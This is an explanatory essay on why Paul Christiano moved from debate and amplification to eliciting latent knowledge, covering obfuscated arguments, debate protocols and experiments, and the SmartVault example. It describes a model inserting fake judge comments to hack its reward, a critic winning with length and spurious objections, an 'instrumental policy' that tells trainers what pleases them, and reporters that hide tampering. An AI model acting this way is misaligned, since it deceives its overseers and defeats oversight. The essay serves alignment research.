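# Why Paul Christiano moved from AI safety via debate to eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments

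## What debate and amplification were meant to do, and how Christiano judged them

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want of them. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He helped invent two methods by which people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves: debate and iterated amplification. Between 2020 and 2022, his research turned to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, including what its supervisors cannot see, and then to heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it.

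Christiano had come to see that both methods were limited, because a model learns things from its training data that nobody can recover by breaking a question into smaller questions. The obfuscated arguments problem was a further difficulty. A debater can win with a long false argument whose errors neither side can locate. Christiano put the two problems in this order in March 2021, in the comments under his post *My research methodology* (2021). He gave separate reasons for returning from applied work to theory.

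### Two methods and one tree

Debate and amplification both address a shortage of usable human feedback. If a person can do a task, an AI can learn by imitation. If a person can't do it but can recognise a good result, the AI can learn from the person's ratings. But for some harder tasks, a person looking at the finished answer can't tell whether it is right.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents see the same question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train by playing it repeatedly. The proposal rests on the hope that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

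One of their own examples, counting primes, shows how debate works, even with small numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. The judge doesn't want to check a hundred numbers, so Alice must split her claim into 15 primes from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The judge can check that these add up to 26. Bob knows that the second count is wrong and points to it. Alice splits that count into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob points to the second range. After six splits, Alice is defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge checks that number and finds that it is 7 times 13, so Bob wins.

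Alice's claim about the 100 numbers splits into claims about each half, then about halves of those halves, and so on down to single numbers. Together these claims form an argument tree, in which a claim is broken into subclaims until each is simple enough for a person to judge. The debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. Because Alice's total is false, at least one subclaim at every level must also be false, so an opponent who can always find it will lead the judge to a plain error.

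Iterated amplification works through the same tree from the bottom up. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines its simplest form as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a person answers a question with M's help. If M can count the primes in a range of 25 numbers, a person can ask it about two such ranges and add the results to get a count for 50. Once M has learned to produce that count directly, the person and M together can do the same for 100. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the idea on algorithmic tasks and found that a model could learn complex behaviour efficiently this way, with no external reward function.

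So both methods need the hard question to break down into steps that a person can judge. In a podcast interview in December 2021, Christiano told Daniel Filan that whatever such a method trains an AI to do must break down into pieces a person can do alone. He thought of this as a crude upper bound on the whole family of methods, though he expected others to dispute it. His example of something that doesn't break down was the height of the Eiffel Tower, which nobody can work out by answering easier questions; somebody has to go and look. A neural network learns a great many facts of that kind in training.

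### What the complexity results establish

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and asked which questions H could settle with help.

On its own H can settle the problems in the class P. If a single agent proposes a solution x and H checks it, the reach grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. An opponent adds another layer. Alice now wins only if she has a statement x such that, for every reply y from Bob, H still finds in her favour:

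∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question. With more turns the formula lengthens to ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), Alice choosing at each "there exists" and Bob at each "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, a textbook theorem applies: every problem in PSPACE has this form. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided that a description of its state stays small. The 2018 result follows at once. For any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in debate gives the right answer.

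A later addition extends debate to NEXP, the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A solution may be exponentially long, far too long for the judge to read. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) allowed a debater to cross-examine copies of the opponent that can't communicate with one another. A liar must then either commit to every detail of the argument in advance, which lets the honest debater point to the flaw, or risk having the copies contradict each other.

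In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates were far from reliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or claimed afterwards to have meant whatever suited them. Cross-examination seemed to help against the second tactic.

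The theorems support debate as a training method less than their breadth suggests, because they give the debaters unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the true count for each half to point to the false one. That is easy for numbers up to 100. For numbers of 1,000 binary digits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which no computer will ever perform. The theorem assumes that Bob knows the answer anyway, but a real Bob might be sure that Alice is wrong without knowing where her error is.

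In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) criticise both the PSPACE and the NEXP results for leaving open whether actual models could carry out the honest strategy, and whether limits on computation favour the liar. Christiano's team had met the problem in late 2019, as arguments too "big" for either debater to understand. Barnes and Christiano (2020) named it "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update*.

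Irving and colleagues had themselves called the complexity results only analogies, and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Their one experiment was small and involved no human judge or language. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate between two agents raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

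### The worst-case standard

Christiano judged debate and amplification by a strict standard, and neither satisfied him. He described the standard in *My research methodology* in March 2021, within two months of leaving OpenAI. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rules out a training method as soon as he can tell any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI or can't compete with less careful methods. A story counts as plausible until he finds that it contradicts itself or conflicts with something he knows about the world. He then looks for a new method that avoids the failure in the story, and tries to think of another story in which the new method fails.

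His first example is ordinary human feedback. A model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos rate well. If the model understands the world better than the raters do, some plans may gain influence in ways no human can see and use it to make the cameras show pleasant but false scenes. Those scenes can look better than any future that could really happen, so the search selects a plan that produces them. Christiano thought this pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. That was more than enough for his purposes, so he moved on to methods that give the raters AI assistants, including debate and amplification. He argued against those with a story about inaccessible information, which is information a model has but can't be trusted to report.

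Imitative generalization is a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data. Christiano objected to it by imagining an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, but then noticed that this was impossible, since the simulation would have to include the computer running it. The difficulty remained, however, because an AI that reasons in terms alien to people raises it too.

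Working this way is faster, because thinking of one way an algorithm might fail usually takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. It also lets researchers study toy cases, which are easier to reason about, since a method that must work in every case must work in those too. And they don't have to guess what future AI will look like. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this search for failures at 25–50%. A few weeks later, in a question-and-answer session (*AMA*), he said about 50-50, and named this as perhaps his biggest disagreement with the people around him, who were fond of the project but doubted that it would succeed. He argued by analogy with theoretical computer science, where in his experience people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to see clearly why they can't. If he failed, he hoped at least to end up with a simple hard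 case that explained the failure.

The models in these stories are unrealistic, since no neural network will learn to simulate physics from the bottom up or derive everything from a list of axioms. Christiano still thought a failure in these stories counted against a method. He expected the thinking of powerful models to be messy but probably to include steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, and he knew of no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. As a model gets bigger and messier, it becomes more likely that some part is easy to understand, but less likely that every part is. If a method handled the simple cases but failed on complex ones, he would move on to the complex ones.

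This seems a good defence of simple cases as a starting point. It is weaker as evidence that a method which fails on them would fail in practice, since the step from simple models to real ones rests on Christiano's scepticism rather than on an argument. But rejecting a method under the worst-case standard only means that someone has found a credible way for it to go wrong, and doesn't predict that it will. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered, and he wanted theoretical and empirical work to continue at the same time.

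The standard also explains why Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who both helped invent debate, worried to different degrees about the same difficulties. Christiano recalled discussing the limits of amplification at OpenAI, largely with Irving, the debate paper's lead author. He thought Irving had never been as worried as he was, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice.

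### From OpenAI to ARC

Christiano's doubts are older than the debate paper. Until mid-2017, he wrote in the comments under *My research methodology*, he thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients. The main dates after that are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues propose debate |
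| October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues publish their experiments with iterated amplification |
| July–December 2019 | The OpenAI team tests debate with people and adds cross-examination |
| June 2020 | Christiano describes the problem of inaccessible information |
| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments |
| End of January 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI |
| March 2021 | He sets out the worst-case standard |
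| April 2021 | He announces ARC |
| December 2021 | ARC publishes its report on ELK |
| November 2022 | ARC publishes its first formal work on heuristic arguments |

Christiano denied that trouble with debate had sent him back to theory, though the rows for December 2020 and January 2021 might suggest it. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked him what made the case against amplification strong enough to start on a different algorithm, Christiano answered that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was now returning to it for a variety of reasons. He wrote that the reason was "definitely not" that he now believed the algorithms weren't ready.

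Christiano gave a similar account of leaving OpenAI in the question-and-answer session. He said he left mainly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He had always expected to return to that work, and would probably have done so sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. Many of the colleagues he talked to were also leaving, which played some part in his decision. It felt like a good time to change the team's management too, though he acknowledged that this reason might have been a rationalisation. He remained enthusiastic about OpenAI's applied alignment work and still recommended it to others.

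This is Christiano's own account of his motives, but the dates partly support it. He had thought amplification was incomplete for about three years before he left, and he spent those years mostly on applied work. His denial is only about why he changed jobs when he did, and leaves open why he didn't go back to improving debate once he was free to choose his problems.

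## The obfuscated arguments problem and the replies to it

A month before he left OpenAI, Christiano published a reason to doubt that better rules could make debate work. He and Beth Barnes, who was also at OpenAI, had changed the rules each time dishonest players found a way to win, until they came across a winning strategy they couldn't block.

### The repairs, and what they left

In the puzzle debates that Barnes and Christiano describe, the debaters understood the physics and the judges mostly didn't. The team first found judges through Positly, an online service for recruiting study participants, but many judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition kept the puzzles hard for the judges, who stood in for people overseeing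 an AI that knows more than they do.

To stop the dodging, the team made each side commit to a list of claims, and each new round addressed an objection to one of them. Some dishonest debaters then made claims that were all true but misleading in combination. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better given these claims, and debaters could dispute that too. Because a losing debater could return to the same question forever, the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

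If something has a 98% chance of being true and a liar puts it at 99.99%, a judge who simply picks the better prediction will prefer the liar 98% of the time. The team therefore also switched to a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Since nobody can copy a person for cross-examination, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

These rules forced a liar to make definite claims and stand by them, but a liar could follow them and still win by giving a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano show such arguments for three puzzles, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, this strategy was possible for every physics question they had studied. They give no failure rate, so their evidence shows that skilled people can find the strategy, but not how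 often a trained model would.

They credit Irving and others with raising, several years earlier, the general problem that the best play in some debates is too hard to compute. They added the observation that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that the result was hard to tell from honest play.

### One false step in a million

The clearest example comes from formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. She then claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"), which together imply F. A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false. So if A is true, her false claim is A ⇒ F, and if A is false, her false claim is A, but neither debater knows which.

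She can then split each claim again. To defend any claim X, she picks a new fifty-fifty statement B and claims B ⇒ X and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, so are both of these. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and B decides which. (Claiming B itself would be a mistake, because B might be false even where X is true, and that would put a second error in the tree.) If she uses B to split A, and another statement C to split A ⇒ F, she has four claims, and exactly one is false:

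| If A is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each further split doubles the number of claims, but still only one of them is false. At depth 20 there are 1,048,576 claims, and a judge who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

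The method is less precise for arguments in ordinary language. The liar looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. After many repetitions, either her answer is right or she has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever she wants.

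### Why honest arguments suffer too

A judge could stop the liar by refusing to trust long arguments whenever the other side says there must be an error somewhere, but the judge would then reject honest arguments too.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody can find its prime factors. An honest debater says that the number is composite, and offers a primality test with a proof that the test works. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the proof of the primality test, saying that it must contain an error somewhere. When the judge checks individual steps, the dishonest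 debater is right almost as often as the honest one, who is always right.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. It was harder to tell honest physics arguments from obfuscated ones. Two honest trees already had around 30 steps with less than half of each written out. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. An expert may be confident that they could spot any flaw, but if that confidence comes from having seen many similar problems, the judge can't check it.

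### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The PSPACE theorem still holds, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have. They had hoped that a model's clever internal concepts would let it navigate an enormous argument, unpacking only the parts that the judge needed to see. They now called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA.

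MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but not trustworthy, provides a written proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices. If the answer is yes, some proof passes with probability above 2/3. If the answer is no, every proof fails with probability above 2/3. In practice, this means the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument and have somebody check it. If they can do that, they hardly need a debate, because they could give their arguments to a model trained to imitate a human checker.

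This is a much weaker claim than the one about PSPACE, where the full argument may be exponentially long. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theory should centre on learning, though it still calls it tempting to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could trust a long argument if it was robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong, because random checks will then find an error. They doubted that robust arguments, or ones short enough to check in full, could justify many important decisions. For the other decisions, people would need either a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws or a way to trust what models learn from data, which imitative generalization aimed to provide. Amplification has the same weakness as debate, since a person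 may break a question into parts that the model can't answer.

### Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate

The first formal reply, the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), stayed within this limit. One debater writes out the whole argument and the other points to a wrong step. For a computation of T steps, the honest side needs only about T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however large T becomes, so a person could supervise the drafting of a long contract by judging a few sentences. But the model still has to produce every line of reasoning that a person would need, which takes the most work for the arguments that had worried Barnes and Christiano.

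Two years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to following a single path down the argument tree and changed the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues there. In each round, she scores if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she named. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob lies at first and turns honest later, he loses more than he has gained.

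Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she hides the error again in the next round, he'll be off by at most 0.01. Since her reward depends on the size of his error, she gains almost nothing by lying.

The theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can win against any Bob, provided that she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is stable. And for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who holds her gains close to zero on average, using not much more computation than she does. The second part doesn't require stability, so the protocol rejects some true answers but doesn't reward false ones. However, the proof constructs Bob using a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires the correct answers.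 This establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

Stability means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4, no matter how many studies there are. But when a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ is q.

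The amount of training needed grows with ρ raised to the power of the tree's depth. In the logic construction, every claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2. At depth 20, that gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, which is exactly the number of final claims. For an honest argument of this shape, the theorem gives no advantage over random checking.

An early preprint of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as authors. The definition above is the corrected one.

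### Whether it should change minds

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes wrote the leading comment. She was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed.

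Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why. He suggested that Barnes might have already known that the only difficulty was getting true answers accepted, and that if so, most other people should still learn a good deal from the paper. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way, since anyone can block liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. When Thomas Kwa asked what kind of claim might have no stable argument, she said that the definition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

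A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory also assumes the two have similar abilities and know the same things, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, the guarantee fails.

Barnes seems to have been right about the examples, and a later theorem makes the point more precise. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob can win immediately by showing that a few errors would overturn her conclusion, for example if she claims a majority based on 50 papers out of 99. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using weights he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one with a false answer. This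 protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would judge is to ask. For the logic construction at depth 20, their bound implies that Bob and the judge together would have to settle at least 524,288 steps to be right three times out of four. Within this model, better rules can't remove the obfuscated arguments problem. Li and colleagues suggest that a way around it might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had expressed a similar hope in 2025, for a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one.

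Dropping the opponent doesn't avoid the issue either. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover, and Li and colleagues note that one of its two main results also assumes that the computation is robust to a small fraction of wrong answers.

### Debate as a training method

Early attempts to train language models as debaters produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first. The most informative test so far is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another's reward.)

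Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model that was not trained further, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% when she trained without Bob and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two results.

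More importantly, after the peak, Alice learned to fool the judge when Bob was absent, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. She inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training, she was doing this about 90% of the time. Her accuracy held up when Bob was in the game.

Bob learned to fool the judge too. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors. In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob's intended role to a determined defence lawyer's, and admit that his critiques also contained silly appeals in bold and capital letters. They accept some dishonesty from Bob because only Alice's first answer is used in deployment.

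Other results from 2026 are mixed. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became easier to fool. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould and colleagues, including Pfau, approximated training by sampling several responses and keeping the best. Choosing among ten responses raised accuracy by 20–40%, but optimising the critic as well as the solver added little, even though debate relies on competition between the two. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate beat consultancy, where a single AI argues its case, only if the weak judge was already capable enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator game and report misaligned incentives, even though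 the rewards were designed to match the theory.

The DeepMind result is good evidence that a critic can keep a judge from being misled for longer. It provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, since writing one short critique of a mathematics solution doesn't require searching a tree for an error deep inside it. Irving had complained in the 2025 thread that experiments since the original debate paper were too weak to detect the problem. He wanted new data sets designed to test for it, and Barnes wanted well-trained human judges and a demand for very high reliability, as in her own experiments.

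A model might know things for which there is no argument that people can understand, and even the protocol that Barnes hoped for would leave these out. Barnes used Christiano's example of knowledge without a compact, stable argument: a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation.

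## From inaccessible information to eliciting latent knowledge

Translation was an old objection to amplification. Rohin Shah recalled people raising it in about 2016, and Christiano remembered discussing it at a workshop around then. In June 2020, Christiano named the general problem "inaccessible information".

His main example was a model that predicts what Alice will say. Its trainers can wait for her to speak, then correct its mistakes. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But nobody can check a report of her thoughts, so trainers can't use the same method to teach the model to report them. Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check will also report it correctly. He called everything else inaccessible. For instance, what a computer screen shows is accessible, but whether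 someone has broken into the computer may not be.

### The policy of saying what scores well

Trainers could ask for Alice's thoughts anyway, and reward answers that are plausible and consistent with each other. Christiano worried that two different policies would do well under this training. One is to honestly translate the model's picture of Alice into words. The other, which he called the instrumental policy, is to work out which answer will please the trainer most and give that one. The instrumental policy may well be easier to learn, because a model that predicts people well can already predict its trainer, whereas an honest model must also learn to put its internal picture into language. A weak model following the instrumental policy would misjudge the trainer and get caught, but a strong one would score at least as well as an honest model, and better whenever the truth looks wrong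 to the trainer.

Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, used the motion of the planets to illustrate the problem in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020). Suppose people had invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, and trained a network to predict where the planets will appear in the sky. The network has presumably learned something equivalent to the law of gravity. If people then train it to explain itself, they can't check its explanations against the true law, because they don't know that law. They can only reward explanations that are short and sound plausible, and many different explanations would meet that standard.

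Christiano thought competition would make this matter. He imagined a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily checked metrics. It would sacrifice everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. People who could use only the accessible part of what their AI knew would be in a similar position, and might lose to AIs that used everything they knew to pursue other goals.

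He concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a scalable solution on its own, since each would eventually encounter knowledge that breaking down questions never produces. In the same post he called amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. When a commenter asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said no, he was trying to identify the hard cases for amplification and suspected that they would be hard for other methods too.

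### Why a debater can't lay out the justification

Christiano explained the mechanism more fully in *My research methodology*. In his example, an AI learns to model the world from a great many videos. Training searches through possible models and keeps one that predicts the videos well. That model also predicts events off screen, such as what code is running on a computer, and these predictions are valuable.

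To persuade a judge of such a prediction, a debater would have to show why this model of the world is better than the alternatives, and the evidence for that is the training data. Suppose the data is a billion videos. An argument tree could split them into halves, then quarters, and so on down to single videos, with a summary of what each part shows. That would take nearly a billion summaries, too many and too complex for the trained AI to have memorised. It also can't work them out again when it answers, because the search that produced them took far more computation than answering a question does. The debater can therefore make the prediction but can't give the judge the argument for it.

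With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can't find the error in the liar's tree. When the information is inaccessible, she can't produce a tree of her own, even without a liar to oppose her. People must then either ignore the AI's model of the world, which makes them uncompetitive, or rely on it without being able to ask what is happening off screen.

### The reply of March 2021

Shah thought inaccessible information was mostly a clearer statement of objections people had made years before, so he asked Christiano what had changed. In the rest of his answer, Christiano recounted the history of his own views.

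Christiano wrote that there had always been stories about how amplification could fail. His optimism had perhaps peaked while he was writing a post about ALBA, an early form of the idea, and by the time he finished the post he basically had a story about how ALBA could fail. He also saw no sharp line between changing an algorithm a lot and starting a new one.

In 2016 Christiano thought that learning might happen inside the tree of questions, which would go through the evidence itself. Around then he also began to think that amplification would at best supply well-considered starting beliefs, which could be updated on the evidence. In 2021 he still didn't find it obvious that learning inside the tree was impossible, and he didn't think anyone had written up a very clean argument that it was.

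Christiano thought the "big issue" was that the intermediate results of learning are too large to memorise and take too much computation to reproduce. Even if a model could memorise very large trees, amplification and debate probably couldn't work with them, for reasons like those in Barnes's report on obfuscated arguments. He thought this second problem should also have been obvious in advance, but too many things had looked like they might be broken for each to get the attention it deserved.

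Christiano moved towards applied work in 2016, and he said this was a large part of why his views stopped changing so quickly. He knew plenty of people who thought the move was unreasonable and that going back would be just as unreasonable. But by early 2018 he had come to think that amplification needed "more fundamental extra ingredients". Irving, who had a more practical standard, never fully shared this worry.

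Christiano also said that in 2016 and 2017 he hadn't known exactly what safety required. He had a vague idea that the overseer must be well informed about what the AI is doing, and he had to work through many examples before he felt sure which parts of this were hard or necessary. His 2020 posts mostly published thinking he had already done, though his thinking had also become clearer.

This is a recollection, but his answer to another question in the same thread somewhat supports it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why Christiano had denied in June 2020 that he was more pessimistic than before, when he published a new method a month later. Christiano answered that the June post dealt with the same kinds of hard cases as a post he had written a year and a half earlier. His answer implies that he had written about the worry by about the start of 2019, before the OpenAI team ran its debates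 about physics puzzles and encountered obfuscated arguments. It doesn't show how much each problem mattered to him afterwards.

### Imitative generalization

The new method was imitative generalization, which Christiano first called "learning the prior". He hoped it could solve the problem that inaccessible information posed for debate and amplification. He had expected that solving it would require larger changes to both methods.

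Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explained it with dog breeds. Suppose every husky in a labelled set of photographs D is standing on snow, while some huskies in a new, unlabelled set are on grass. A network may learn that a husky is a fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a photo with white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit D perfectly, but the second fails on grass. A person would find the first far more believable, and the method makes use of that judgement. It searches for a set of written instructions Z that maximises

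log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every photo x in D with its label y. Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and P(y | x, Z) is how likely that person would think the label if the instructions were true. The two husky rules tie on the sum. If people think the wolf-like rule is 100 times as plausible as the white-pixel rule, it wins by that factor. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate them. The step from snow to grass comes from human judgement, and the networks only have to imitate people on the kinds of examples they were trained on.

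For knowledge beyond human level, Z might be as long as a library. Christiano proposed that two models could debate what follows from it, quoting short passages to the judge, so debate still had a role in the new method. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words, so Barnes suggested that Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But the notes might be wrong. Labelling a snow detector as a husky detector fits D as well as the correct label does, so people would have to spot the mistake from the network's structure. Barnes called the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

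In July 2020 Christiano knew of no remaining candidate for a fundamental obstacle. By the following March he had a failure story, the one about an AI that models the world atom by atom. To predict a video, the instructions Z must include all the low-level facts about the atoms. If the pixels can be read directly off those facts, adding a further statement, such as which atoms make up a person, doesn't improve the predictions, so the sum stays the same. But it adds another claim that might be false, which lowers Prior(Z). The search therefore favors a Z without the statements that people need to understand what is going on. So Christiano went back to improving or replacing the method.

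### The SmartVault

Nine months later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this difficulty its main subject. According to the paper, Christiano had started from the fear that training might produce a capable agent with goals of its own, and had turned to imitative generalization as a way to learn what such an agent knows without creating it. The obvious obstacle was that people might obtain the agent's model of the world but be unable to use it, because they couldn't tell which parts corresponded to things they cared about. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the task of finding that correspondence "ontology identification".

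"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI controls the machinery. Its core is a predictor that uses the video so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's earlier example with cameras, the AI picks actions whose predicted videos people rate well, and some of these actions may end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture on the camera.

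If a thief fakes the camera's picture and the predictor correctly predicts that it will show a diamond, the predictor's internal computation must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and ask how it will answer in cases where people can't be.

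They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

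| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters match those labels. Nobody can label the third, so nothing in the training data favours the translator. If the labellers make any mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

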